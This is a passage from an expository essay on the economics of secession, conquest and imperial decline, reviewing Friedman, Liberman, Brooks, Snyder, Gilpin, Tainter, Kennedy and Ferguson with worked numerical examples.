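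Le Breton and Weber (2003) prove that, under quite general assumptions, there are payments that prevent secession. The payments should narrow the gap between favoured and disadvantaged regions without closing it. When people are evenly spread, the rule is to compensate disadvantaged regions for half of their disadvantage. Friedman's review suggests that Quebec's special treatment within Canada may be such a payment.

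Such payments are rare, however, and Spolaore gives several reasons. A government can't easily measure how much a region dislikes its laws, and every region has an incentive to exaggerate. Some payments may also have to go from poor regions to rich ones. Even when the amount is clear, a central government can promise a tax break to stop a region from leaving and withdraw it once leaving has become harder, much as Myerson's ruler can cheat a governor who is about to retire. Italy made its promises to the German-speaking province of Bolzano more believable through a 1971 treaty with Austria that allowed disputes to go to the International Court of Justice.

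Payments from rich regions to poor ones are much more common, but they may weaken a country. A region's wealth is not necessarily related to how far its people's views are from the government's, and the payments give rich regions a reason to leave.

If payments fail, the regions may fight. Spolaore assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons, as in the earlier contest over a distant place. In the example, the North and South together win independence one time in three. If their loss from the union's policies is 12 instead of 10, they win half the time, and at 24 they win four times in five. A foreign enemy can remove the motive for leaving. If the need for defence raises the cost of a separate government from 12 to 15, the union saves each person 10, just enough to offset the policies that northerners and southerners dislike. The Roman historian Sallust thought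 that fear of an enemy had held the Republic together until it destroyed Carthage. But a foreign threat also gives the Centre more reason to resist, so a separatist war may become less likely to succeed without becoming less violent.

### Federal systems and schooling

A country can reduce the loss to its regions by letting them decide some matters for themselves. Schools and local law can differ by region while everyone shares one army and one currency. Rulers who took tribute from vassals instead of governing them directly did something similar.

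Federal systems may also help regions secede, since regional governments have their own officials, revenue and sometimes armed men. Some scholars think that federal institutions made it easier for the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia to break apart. In a model that Spolaore describes, more autonomy reduces the incentive to secede only in countries that are already highly decentralised, while a little more autonomy in a centralised country can increase that incentive. This could explain why the historical cases differ, though the level of decentralisation at which the effect reverses depends on how effective force is.

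Rulers can also try to make their subjects more alike. In the line model, schools that taught a common language and loyalty would lower a. Halving a would reduce the efficient number of nations from ten to about seven. The benefit to a ruler grows with δ, the share of his subjects he has to satisfy. With ga at 400 and k at 1, the combined cost of distance and government deducted from his revenue is √(800δ) per subject. Halving a lowers that cost from 4 to 2.8 for a ruler who needs 2 per cent of his subjects, and from 20 to 14.1 for one who needs half of them, a saving five times as large.

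Spolaore uses this difference in incentives to explain why the autocratic Ottoman government could tolerate very diverse minorities while more democratic states tried to build nations through education, propaganda and sometimes violent repression. The heterogeneity cost therefore depends partly on policy, and a state that can wait for these policies to work may be able to hold more territory than its people's present differences would allow. Nation-building can also provoke the resistance it aims to prevent, since a minority that accepted a distant emperor may object to a government that closes its schools.

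The important differences between populations also change over time. The division between Protestants and Catholics helped determine borders in the Low Countries, but the division between Dutch and French speakers has since become more important there.

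## What conquered territory yields

The revenue-seeking rulers in Alesina and Spolaore's model charge every subject the same tax. Real rulers have taxed whatever they could, and in *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations*, Friedman (1977) argues that the main source of revenue determines the shape of states. He assumes that land goes to the ruler who can gain most from it, so borders end up where they maximise the combined revenue of all states, net of collection costs. He therefore expects states to be large where the main source of revenue is trade and small where it is land, and to have closed borders or a single culture where it is labour.

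### Tolls, land and labour

Suppose a trade route would carry 100 shiploads a year without tolls, and each unit of toll drives one shipload away. A single ruler does best with a toll of 50, which raises 2,500. If two rulers each hold half the route, each ignores the revenue the other loses when his toll drives ships away. Each charges about 33, only about 33 shiploads sail, and together the two rulers raise about 2,200. Nine rulers would raise only 900 in total. Whoever unites the route gains the difference, so each stretch is worth more to him than to its present owner.

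Ten small rulers can collect the same rent from land as one large ruler, because land can't move, and the small rulers live closer to the fields. Workers can move, so if two rulers share a language area, each loses workers when he taxes them more than his neighbour does. A single ruler of the whole area can tax workers much more heavily, because they would have to learn a foreign language to escape. Closing the border also lets a ruler tax more heavily, because it makes leaving harder.

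In the abstract that Isegoria quotes, Friedman says the theory fits European history from Roman times to the present, but he calls his numerical tests preliminary. The broad outline is plausible. Rome united the shores of the Mediterranean, the main trade route of its world. After long-distance trade shrank, lords whose income came from land divided up the west. In the last two centuries, states that conscripted and taxed their citizens have increasingly had borders close to language boundaries.

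The details fit the theory less well. In the second century BC, the Roman treasury relied heavily on booty, indemnities and mines. Dozens of medieval lords collected tolls along the Rhine for centuries, although a single ruler could have collected more. Territory evidently doesn't always go to the ruler who values it most, since that ruler must first buy out or defeat the present owners. Germany and Italy also united before taxes on wages raised much money, though Prussia was already conscripting its young men, which is another kind of tax on labour. Nationalism could explain the same borders without reference to taxes.

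### What ruthless occupiers extracted

Many scholars of international relations came to assume that conquering a modern country no longer paid. In this "quagmire" view, nationalism leads people to fight, strike and sabotage until the occupier spends more than it takes. Suppose an occupied economy produces 100 a year, and the occupier takes 40 per cent of that and spends 10 on a garrison, for a gain of 30. If resistance cuts output to 60 and raises the cost of troops and police to 30, the occupier takes 24 and loses 6.

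Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) argues that ruthless invaders can avoid this. If terror and informers bring the occupier's costs to 20 but keep output at 90, the occupier takes 36 and gains 16. Industrial societies have more to take than farming ones and may even be easier to coerce, because people who grow no food of their own have to work or starve. Liberman examined the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, the Japanese empire and the Soviet bloc. According to Alex Danchev's *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), Liberman estimates that, overall, an unwilling vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

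Research on Nazi Europe supports him on the scale of extraction. *Paying for Hitler's War*, by Scherner and White, reports that money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output, and by 1943 half of the French workforce was employed in the German war effort. Denmark delivered only about a tenth of its production, a difference that Scherner and White attribute to politics. Tooze reports in *Chartbook 186 solicitous dictatorship* that the historian Götz Aly put the share of the war's cost that came from plunder far higher, at 70 per cent. Aly's figure includes property taken from German and Austrian Jews. Such estimates also depend on how they treat the regime's borrowing from its own citizens.

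After its defeat in 1940, France paid "occupation costs" of 400 million francs a day. This was more than the German authorities could spend, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, and by 1943 the charge had risen to 500 million. In *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White use a model of the French economy to estimate that the payments required a 16 per cent cut in consumption for twenty years.

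Much resistance was unarmed. Dutch farmers kept some of their production out of the official statistics, and Scherner and White cite an estimate that this clandestine production amounted to 20 to 25 per cent of the country's farm output. But they judge that such evasion did not greatly hamper the occupiers.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that modern nationalism makes exploitation impossible. They are weaker evidence of what a province yields in the long run, because Germany held western Europe for only about four years. An occupier can seize stocks of fuel and machinery only once, and can run down factories for a few years without paying to replace them.

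Liberman attributes the poor returns from Belgium during the First World War, and from the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, to a lack of ruthlessness. To test this, a historian would have to measure ruthlessness separately from the amount extracted. Otherwise any occupation that yielded little could count as too gentle.

### What Liberman's accounts leave out

Liberman excludes the costs of the war and of outside powers' responses. His accounts therefore help a ruler decide whether to keep conquered land, but not whether to conquer it. Danchev objects that conquest was unprofitable once these costs are included, since Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war and Japan's advance into Southeast Asia led to war with the United States. Liberman acknowledges that such costs make most expansion unprofitable.

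Liberman's choice of cases may also exaggerate the returns. In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) points out that it includes only countries that an invader conquered and then tried to exploit. People who resist an invasion fiercely would probably also resist an occupation, so the sample leaves out many of the worst prospects. Hitler exploited France, but he might have had much more trouble exploiting Britain. The average return on past conquests is therefore a poor guide to the return on the next one.

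The Soviet bloc is Liberman's only case from after 1945. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but little from its other satellites. Brooks cites a study from RAND, an American research institute, which estimated that the cost of the Soviet empire reached 3 per cent of Soviet gross national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 per cent of that cost, or about 2 per cent of national product. In 1988 a report put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year, a figure that shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov.

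Liberman replies that the satellites spent more on their own armies than they received in subsidies, so the Soviet Union still gained overall. This depends on what those armies were worth. Soviet troops had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and Brooks doubts that either country's soldiers would have fought loyally for Moscow. He also thinks Eastern Europe may have been quiet only because of the subsidies and the large Soviet garrisons. If so, both were part of the cost of occupation. Brooks has the stronger case, although nobody can say exactly how many of the troops were there to control the population and how many to face NATO.

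### Skills and supply chains

Brooks also argues that conquering an advanced economy would now yield less even if nobody resisted, because more of its wealth depends on skill. An invader could once send machinery and food home. He can move a few scientists, as the Soviet Union did with Germans after 1945, but moving a whole workforce would destroy much of what made it valuable. Skilled work is also harder to monitor. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but he can't easily tell whether an engineer is solving a problem or wasting time. The conqueror would therefore have the same problem of hidden information with much of the workforce that a ruler has with his governors.

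Investment suffers too. Few people will finance a risky invention if a conqueror can confiscate the proceeds and no parliament or court in the conquered country can hold him to a promise. The damage accumulates. Suppose an occupier takes 40 per cent of an economy that produces 100 a year, and spends 20 a year on holding it. He gains 20 in the first year. If lost investment and departing experts shrink output by 5 per cent a year, his annual gain disappears after about fourteen years.

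Production has also spread across borders. A conqueror who captures a country's car industry may get only the transmission factory, while the engines and body panels are made elsewhere. He can try to sell transmissions to the foreign firm that used them, but that firm will look for a safer supplier. Companies also form alliances to develop new technology. In information technology and biotechnology, new agreements rose from an average of 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. An invader might therefore capture only part of a technology, and might destroy a partner his own firms relied on.

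A state can also buy what it might otherwise conquer. By 1989, American companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks thinks this helps explain why the United States did not want to annex Canada. But the two countries were also allies and democracies, which makes the example less convincing.

Liberman answers part of this by arguing that computers and cameras that help people organise also help the police watch them. Spread-out production can also raise the value of a place rather than lower it. If a conquered factory makes a component that nobody else can make, its new owner can charge foreign firms a very high price until they find a substitute. Brooks accepts that the price would depend on the alternatives, but expects firms to have many.

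Brooks limits his conclusion to the most advanced countries. He says that no single argument is decisive and that there are too few cases for a strong test. His later work is also more cautious about the benefits of economic integration. According to New Books Network's page on *The Political Economy of Security* (2026), he examines sixteen ways economic factors affect conflict and finds that globalised manufacturing sometimes promotes peace and sometimes harms it.

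### Rising wages and temporary advantages

Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner (2011) argue in *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development* that as a country accumulates capital, it gains less from conquest and conquest costs more. Its workers produce more and earn higher wages, so the army has to pay soldiers more to match what they could earn elsewhere. Meanwhile, land and minerals become a smaller part of what makes the country rich, and trade becomes a cheaper way to obtain them than conquest.

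A new military technology can reverse this by reducing the number of soldiers a conquest needs, but the advantage disappears once rivals and subjects acquire the technology. The table illustrates the argument with a province that yields 150 a year.

| Stage | Soldiers needed | Wage | Cost of holding | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor empire | 100 | 1 | 100 | +50 |
| Wages double | 100 | 2 | 200 | −50 |
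| New weapon | 50 | 2 | 100 | +50 |
| Weapon spreads | 100 | 2 | 200 | −50 |
| Wages double again, another new weapon | 50 | 4 | 200 | −50 |

The empire expands when it gets the first new weapon and retreats when others copy it. By the last row, wages are so high that an equally good invention no longer makes the province worth holding. Even at constant wages, the province would have been worth holding only until others copied that last weapon. The model thus produces both repeated cycles of empire and a long-run decline in conquest.

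The argument is most convincing for occupation, which needs many people on the ground. It is weaker for conquest, where a rich country can replace soldiers with aircraft and artillery. Rich countries may also recruit foreign or colonial troops at lower wages, as Britain did in India. The model holds only if an empire's wages rise faster than its ability to do without its own soldiers.

### Empires as trading arrangements

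The industrial countries built their largest empires during the trade boom of the nineteenth century, which is odd if trade can replace conquest. Bonfatti and Coşar (2024), in *Rise and Fall of Empires in the Industrial Era*, explain this by treating an empire as a way to lower the cost of trade between an industrial country and its farming colonies, through a common currency, language and legal system. The ruling country taxes away part of the benefit, up to the point where the colony would revolt. It adds colonies until the gain from one more equals the cost of governing and policing it.

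Suppose that a colony spends 100 a year on manufactures, that belonging to an empire saves 20 per cent on purchases from the ruling country, and that holding the colony costs 6. If the ruling country is the only industrial one, the colony buys all its manufactures there, which saves 20 and leaves a surplus of 14. With two equal industrial countries, the colony buys half from each, so the saving falls to 10. With four, it falls to 5, which no longer covers the cost of holding the colony, even though nobody has become better at resisting. As more countries industrialize, the ruling country also does more of its own trade with other industrial countries, exchanging one kind of manufactured good for another.

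Bonfatti and Coşar count 13 empires between 1830 and 1913. Seven of them grew: the Belgian, British, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Russian. They measure an empire's size by the number of countries independent in 2001 that lay inside it, and find a correlation of 0.59 between growth in size and industrial output per head in 1913. The number of independent countries, counted within the same 2001 boundaries, fell as the empires grew and then rose rapidly in the second half of the twentieth century. German and Italian unification does not explain the fall, because this method leaves out the small states that existed before it.

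The correlation fits the model, but industrial countries also had better weapons, which would have made conquest easier whether or not it increased trade. Thirteen cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Studies of trade provide more direct evidence. One that Bonfatti and Coşar cite estimates that belonging to an empire raised trade by at least 43 per cent in the late nineteenth century. In 1913 India took as many British exports as Germany and the United States combined.

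Many African colonies traded far less than India, so their appeal is less obvious. Bonfatti and Coşar argue that these colonies were also very cheap. France spent only 0.29 per cent of its public budget on colonising West Africa between 1844 and 1957. The profits could be high because French trading practices left African producers with only a small fraction of the competitive price for their goods, which cost French Africa an estimated 2 per cent of its output each year from 1898 to 1959. Those who profited could also influence policy without paying most of the cost, much as Roman generals did. The Lyon silk industry pushed for control of Indochina, and merchants in Marseille helped draw the government into Dahomey, now Benin.

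The timing is harder to explain. In their own data on British trade, the exchange of similar goods was already growing before the twentieth century, while Britain was still annexing territory. This is consistent with the model if the trend had not yet gone far enough to make new colonies unprofitable. But the main wave of decolonisation followed the Second World War, which had weakened or defeated most of the colonial powers. Their weakness could explain much of the decolonisation without any change in the value of trade.

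### What would raise the yield again

Conquest would pay better if the things an invader can hold became more valuable. Suppose a state needs ore each year that costs 60 to extract and 100 to buy, and seizing and guarding the mine would cost 70 a year. Owning the mine saves only 40, so buying the ore is cheaper. If scarcity raises the price to 150, owning the mine saves 90 and conquest pays. Food scarcity would make farmland more valuable in the same way, which would somewhat weaken Findlay's reason for expecting industrial peoples to want less land.

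Closed markets can make an even larger difference. If no one will sell the ore and the state's factories lose 300 a year without it, the mine is worth 240 a year after extraction costs. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that powerful states that fear a weaker state's growth can restrict its access to resources and trade, which can lead to war. Liberman likewise thinks that protectionism makes wars of expansion more likely. But conquest can be worth more to a state cut off from trade and still be disastrous, because such a state usually faces a powerful opponent already, as Japan did in 1941.

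The yield also depends on how much the conqueror needs other people's cooperation. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in August 1990, they found that the money had already been transferred out of the country electronically, which could not be done with Kuwait's oil. A few workers can run a mine or an oil field, a guard can see what they produce, and the conqueror can replace them if they refuse to work. Machines that reduced the need for skilled local labour would extend this advantage to other industries. Unless the conqueror uses the output himself, he still needs a buyer, so sanctions can reduce its value.

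Higher yields of this kind don't necessarily produce large empires. In Friedman's theory, land rents favour small states, because controlling more land doesn't raise the rent on each acre. A conqueror who wants a mine gains little from the villages around it, and may do best to take only the mine and a road to the coast.

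## Why great powers overshoot and decline

A ruler who compared costs with gains would stop expanding when the next province would cost more than it brought in. Many great powers have gone further. Germany and Japan, for example, had lost everything they had conquered by 1945 and were under foreign occupation. Governments planned much of this kind of expansion themselves, though some of it came from ambitious generals and officers who seized land without orders. Snyder argues in *Myths of Empire* that ordinary miscalculation alone can't explain it, because the states that overexpanded most kept going despite overwhelming evidence that it was making them less safe.

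### Groups that trade support

Snyder starts with groups that each want something different from expansion. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry wanted orders for battleships, landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, and the army wanted a war plan based on attack. The groups supported one another's demands, which political scientists call logrolling. The fleet alarmed Britain, the tariffs hurt Russia, and the war plan threatened France and Belgium, although no group had set out to make enemies of all four countries.

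Suppose a country consists of ten equal groups that share all taxes equally. Each group has a favourite project, which brings it 10 but costs the country 15, or 1.5 per group. The groups in power carry out one another's projects.

| Groups in power | Gain or loss for each | Loss for each group outside | Loss for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 3 | +5.5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 6 | +1 | 9 | 30 |
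| 10 | −5 | – | 50 |

Three groups in power do more damage than one, because each has to give the others something in return for their support. With six in power, each gains only 1, and the four outsiders lose so much that they could gain by buying off some members of the coalition if they had votes to bargain with. If all ten took part, everyone would lose, so nobody would agree. Snyder likewise expects the worst overexpansion where a few concentrated interests share power, and less under a single leadership or a democracy. Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder’s “Myths of Empire” (1)*, thinks "oligarchy" is the better word for such a system. Brown points out in *Snyder* that theories that blame narrow interests have trouble explaining how those interests gain control of the state, which Snyder explains by logrolling.

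The groups also have to persuade the public to pay. In Snyder's account, the central myth of empire is that a state can be safe only if it expands. Catherine the Great supposedly said, "That which ceases to grow begins to rot." Supporters of expansion claim that small gains and losses accumulate, that attack is the best defence, and that threats make other states give way. In 1898 British leaders feared that a handful of French explorers at Fashoda, an outpost on the Upper Nile, might dam the river and ruin Egypt. The Egyptians would then revolt, Britain would lose the Suez Canal, India would mutiny and the British economy would collapse. Snyder finds no step in this argument convincing, but it brought Britain and France to the brink of war.

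Some of these beliefs also contradict one another. The Japanese staff officer Ishiwara Kanji decided in the early 1920s that America's greed made war with Japan inevitable. Yet he expected the United States to stand by while Japan seized, piece by piece, the resources it needed to fight that war.

Snyder compares Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and finds that the myths were most extreme in Germany and Japan, which overexpanded most. This fits his theory, but five countries is a small sample, and Germany and Japan had other reasons to feel insecure because they had powerful neighbours or lacked raw materials. Self-serving arguments are also hard to tell from honest mistakes, since, according to Snyder, many of the people who spread the myths came to believe them. The political scientists MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, argue that scholars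 have overstated the power of interest groups to stop a declining state from cutting its commitments.

### Who paid for the British Empire

The economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tried to measure who gained and who paid in the British Empire between 1860 and 1912. Balachandran (1990), in *Imperialism*, reviews their results. Davis and Huttenback examined the profits of 482 British-owned firms and found that, in most sectors, investments in the empire earned more than those at home or in foreign countries until the early 1880s. They then earned less until the early 1900s.

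Defence was the largest cost, at just over £1 a year for each British resident. Davis and Huttenback estimated that without the empire Britain could have spent at the French and German level and saved £0.63 of this. For 40 million people, Britain's approximate population around 1900, that is £25 million a year. They put the whole cost of the empire at £0.71 per head for defence and subsidies, or £0.95 including the cheaper loans and supplies that colonies obtained through London.

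Shareholder lists from 260 firms showed that the upper classes and London businessmen were the keenest buyers of imperial shares. The middle classes paid a disproportionate share of the taxes, while the elites received more in subsidies than they paid. Davis and Huttenback had already suggested in *The Political Economy of British Imperialism* (1982) that the empire redistributed more income within the United Kingdom than it brought in from the colonies. This resembles Snyder's account, but Davis and Huttenback found no clear link between the financial interests of members of parliament and their votes on the empire, so their figures show who gained from the policy but not that those groups caused it.

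The historian Avner Offer replies in *The British Empire, 1870-1914* (1993) that Britain's defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. He also criticises the way Davis and Huttenback worked out investors' returns from company accounts. The £0.63 saving depends on what Britain would have spent without an empire, and an island that imported much of its food would have wanted a large navy anyway. As Balachandran says, any answer needs assumptions about how European politics would have developed if the empire had not existed. (According to the historian Peter Cain, the British themselves had been arguing about whether the empire paid since the late 1840s.)

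The colonies also bore some of the cost. The Gresham College lecture *Who Benefited from the British Empire?* quotes an Indian critic who complained that the government squeezed more and more out of helpless taxpayers, and adds that India paid for imperialism elsewhere. The historian John Ferris's study of the years after the First World War, cited in *The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991), found that India paid about 20 per cent of the British army's operating expenses. Davis and Huttenback's accounts also stop in 1912, two years before the First World War, to which India and the other colonies sent more than two million soldiers. Their evidence that the gains and costs fell on different people is therefore stronger than their evidence that the empire as a whole was a waste of money.

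### Certain losses and reputation

Governments may refuse to give up a losing venture even when no interest group is pressing them to continue. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, even if the gamble is worse on average. Suppose that a ruler loses 10 if he gives up a rebellious province. If he fights, he has a 25% chance of losing nothing and a 75% chance of losing 14. He loses 10.5 on average by fighting, so he should withdraw, but only fighting gives him a chance of losing nothing. Experiments with individuals and small sums are only suggestive evidence about governments. Leaders also have reason to gamble because they may lose office along with the province, while soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the losses from fighting on.

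Concern for reputation can be sensible. Suppose a province loses 2 a year, and abandoning it would give each of four other provinces, worth 8 a year apiece, a 10 per cent chance of breaking away. The ruler would lose 3.2 a year on average by leaving, so he should stay. If the chance is only 5 per cent, he would lose 1.6 and should leave. Nobody knows the true chance, so anyone who wants to stay can easily assume a high one. The British fears about Fashoda were an extreme case of this.

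### Why upkeep outruns income

States can decline without overshooting if upkeep rises faster than income, as Gilpin's Assumption 4 in *Equilibrium and Decline* predicts. Suppose an empire takes in 30 a year and spends 20 on holding its position. If income grows by 1 per cent a year and upkeep by 2 per cent, the surplus disappears after about 41 years.

Gilpin divides a society's income into protection, consumption and investment. As a society ages, he argues, the first two leave a smaller share for investment, which slows the growth that funds all three. In the table, investing 10 per cent of income only maintains the economy, and each further 5 per cent adds one percentage point to growth. The last column shows how long a rival half as large, growing by 3 per cent a year, would take to catch up.

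| Protection | Consumption | Investment | Growth | Years until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 2% | 71 |
| 13% | 72% | 15% | 1% | 35 |
| 16% | 74% | 10% | 0% | 23 |

The cost of protection rises partly because the best weapons become more expensive. Gilpin cites an estimate that the United States in the 1950s and early 1960s spent fifty to a hundred times as much in real terms on its armed forces as Britain had in the 1860s. But the American economy was also far larger, and Gilpin concedes that protection has taken a smaller share of national income in modern times. It therefore seems doubtful that more expensive weapons cause decline in a fast-growing economy.

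Soldiers also become more expensive when civilians grow richer. Roman infantrymen earned 120 denarii a year throughout the second century BC, when a free labourer could earn about 270. According to Coats and Pecquet, Rome began to pay for soldiers' clothing by 123 BC, and Julius Caesar later raised their pay to 225. They estimate that military spending tripled or quadrupled between 150 and 100 BC. But the army was also growing, and the civil wars that followed raised costs much further, so prosperity explains only part of the increase.

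Consumption rises as ordinary people come to expect what only the rich used to have, governments spend more on welfare, and taxes rise as a result. Gilpin quotes the historian Carlo Cipolla's figures for Spain, where revenue from two major taxes rose more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596 while prices a little more than tripled. In the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic, the cost of defence led to higher land taxes, which raised the price of food. Workers then demanded higher wages, which made Dutch goods less competitive.

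A dominant state's allies have little reason to pay their share. Suppose a leader receives 60 per cent of the benefit of an alliance's defences and a smaller ally receives 40 per cent. Each fleet costs 9. The first is worth 20 to the two countries together, the second 16 and the third 10. The leader's share of the first two is worth 12 and 9.6, so it buys both. The ally's share of each fleet is worth less than 9, so it buys none and still enjoys the protection. Neither buys the third, although it is worth more to them together than it costs. Offer uses the economic theory of alliances to explain why defence costs were so unequal within the British Empire. The inequality may therefore mean only that Britain had more to protect, and the example shows that a leader can gain even when it pays for everything.

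Rivals meanwhile copy the leader's technology and methods without the cost of inventing them, and can often adopt the newest version while the leader is still using older equipment. Trade and empire speed this up. Gilpin attributes the shorter span of American dominance partly to the faster spread of American technology. But societies differ in their ability to learn, and some rulers refused to adopt firearms because they didn't want to arm the lower classes. Modern weapons also require an industrial base that a poor rival may not have.

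Assumption 4 describes a tendency, and some states resisted it for centuries. Venice moved resources between defence and investment as needed, and China kept ahead of its neighbours through steady innovation. Since the theory allows decline to take a few decades or a thousand years, a long-lived empire cannot refute it. Gilpin (1988) accepts a similar limitation in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, where his account of great wars can explain past events but cannot produce testable predictions. Of his causes of decline, diffusion and free-riding are the most specific to dominant states, while rising consumption can slow any rich country.

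### Tainter and the cost of solving problems

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave a more general reason for rising upkeep in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists and regiments. They usually try the cheap and effective solutions first, so each later one achieves less for its cost. Many solutions also only return a state to its position before the problem appeared. If an emperor raises a new army to stop a new enemy, his subjects are no safer than before the enemy appeared, but they have another army to feed.

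At first, Rome paid for its wars largely with the wealth of the people it conquered. Once expansion slowed, emperors had to meet each crisis mainly from taxes on the yearly harvest. They repeatedly debased the silver coinage, which went from nearly pure under Augustus to only a few per cent silver by the late 260s. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and demanded more from farmers. Tainter argues that the end of Roman rule in the west was an improvement for some farmers because it removed a government that cost more than it was worth.

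The theory explains well why a state may be unable to return to a cheaper size while its enemies remain. It explains less well why the eastern half of the empire, which had similar institutions, outlasted the western half by nearly a thousand years. The eastern provinces were richer and in some places easier to defend, so the size of the burden alone did not determine which half fell. Nobody has a good measure of complexity, so it is also difficult to show that its returns had turned negative before a collapse.

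### Kennedy's Habsburgs and British

Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) links military power to economic growth. Wealth pays for armed forces, which can protect it, but a state that spends too much on them for too long invests less and grows more slowly than its rivals. Its commitments then exceed its means, often after its relative economic position has begun to weaken.

The Habsburgs of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries fought France, the Ottomans, the rebellious Dutch and the German Protestants, often several at once. Spain's army grew from about 20,000 men in the 1470s to some 300,000 in the 1630s. Despite silver from America, the crown suspended payments to its creditors in 1557 and several more times over the next century. Kennedy also blames how unevenly the burden was shared. Castile paid far more than the other Habsburg kingdoms, and when Madrid tried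 to make the others contribute more, Catalonia and Portugal rebelled in 1640. The Habsburgs are his strongest example because their debts came directly from the wars.

Britain fits the overstretch explanation less well. Its share of the world's manufacturing fell from about 23 per cent in 1880 to 14 per cent in 1913, while its territory and obligations grew. But it spent only around 3 per cent of national income on defence just before the First World War, which is too little to explain slow growth. Germany and the United States had larger populations and were adopting industrial methods that Britain had pioneered, so they would probably have overtaken it even if it had owned no colonies. The spread of these methods explains Britain's relative decline better than military spending does. The two world wars then did far more damage to British finances than the colonies had.

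### The United States after 1987

When Kennedy's book appeared, the United States was spending about 6 per cent of its output on defence and running large budget deficits. He warned that it faced the same problem as earlier leading powers and would have to manage a relative decline, but four years later it was the Soviet Union that collapsed.

The Soviet case supports Kennedy's mechanism. Western estimates put Soviet military spending at 15 per cent of output or more, from a much smaller economy, and Moscow also subsidised its allies. However, central planning would probably have slowed growth even without an arms race. Kennedy had described these weaknesses but did not think collapse was near. Economic trouble also did not determine how Soviet leaders would respond. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking*, Brooks and William Wohlforth report that most scholars thought material decline played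 a significant role in changing Soviet foreign policy but could equally have led to aggression or muddling through.

Predictions of American decline looked wrong by the end of the 1990s, when the economy was growing quickly, the federal budget was in surplus and defence took only about 3 per cent of output. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, recalls that the political scientist Samuel Huntington had counted five waves of such predictions since the 1950s and believed in 1988 that the country was renewing itself. The recovery is still consistent with Kennedy's mechanism, since he would have expected growth to rise as defence spending fell. But his warning did not include the disappearance of the country's main enemy, which made it safe to cut spending, or the new computer technology that also contributed to growth.

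Kennedy disliked being called a "declinist". In a reply to the political scientist Joseph Nye in The New York Review of Books, he stressed that comparing economies is complicated because the result depends on whether one uses exchange rates or what money buys in each country. The same problem affects comparisons with China, whose economy is already larger than America's when measured by what money buys but much smaller at exchange rates.

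In 2019 Carla Norrlof and Wohlforth challenged the assumption that a hegemon's costs must come to exceed its benefits. They argued that military protection, a central position in trade and a widely used currency can reinforce one another, so hegemony may pay for itself. For example, foreigners who want dollars accept lower interest when they lend to the United States. If their demand lowers the interest rate on a $30 trillion debt by half a percentage point, the United States saves $150 billion a year, about a sixth of its defence budget. Wohlforth, Brooks and John Ikenberry had earlier argued, in an abstract posted by the Rising Powers Initiative, that critics greatly overestimate the costs of America's global role and underestimate its benefits.

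This is evidence against the claim that hegemony is always a burden. But it is hard to know how much the dollar's popularity depends on American forces, since other countries have borrowed cheaply without a global navy. Even if the total benefits exceed the costs, some commitments may still lose money, as the sixth province does in an otherwise profitable empire. The wars after 2001 are the obvious candidates. MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, cite a congressional report that put appropriations for the first thirteen years in Iraq and Afghanistan at more than $1.6 trillion, and say that a broader count could reach $6.4 trillion. They judge American efforts to stabilise the region a conspicuous failure.

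### Interest and defence

The historian Niall Ferguson argued in 2025 that a great power which spends more on servicing its debt than on defence risks ceasing to be a great power. He applies the rule to Habsburg Spain, France before the Revolution, the Ottoman Empire and Britain. A government can cut its army next year, but it can't cut the interest it owes without defaulting or letting inflation reduce the value of the debt, so a growing interest bill tends to leave less money for defence. The US government spent more on net interest than on defence in the 2024 financial year (about $882 billion against $874 billion) and in 2025 (about $970 billion against $917 billion).

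A state's interest bill as a share of output equals its debt as a share of output times the average interest rate. If the debt equals one year's output and defence takes 3 per cent, which is close to the American position, the state crosses Ferguson's line and spends more on interest than on defence when the average rate rises above 3 per cent. Whether the debt then grows out of control depends on how the interest rate compares with economic growth. Suppose that taxes cover all spending except interest and the economy grows by 4 per cent a year in money terms. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the debt rises by about one percentage point of output a year, and at 3 per cent it falls by about one.

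Britain is the main counterexample to Ferguson's rule. After the Napoleonic Wars, interest took about half of the government's spending, much more than the army and navy did, and it continued to exceed defence spending for decades. Britain was the world's leading power throughout this period. It had a growing economy and no rival that could match its fleet, so it could afford to spend little on defence. Interest can also overtake defence spending because a state has become safer. If a state spends 45 on defence and 40 on interest, then cuts defence to 35 because an enemy has collapsed, it has broken the rule but improved its finances.

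The rule is therefore more useful as a warning about how little room a government has than as a forecast of decline. It also covers more than imperial overstretch. Even $6.4 trillion is only about a fifth of the federal debt held by the public, which pensions, health care, tax cuts and economic crises have also increased. America's debt owes more to rising consumption, one of Gilpin's other causes of decline, than to the cost of holding distant territory.

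### How often declining powers cut back

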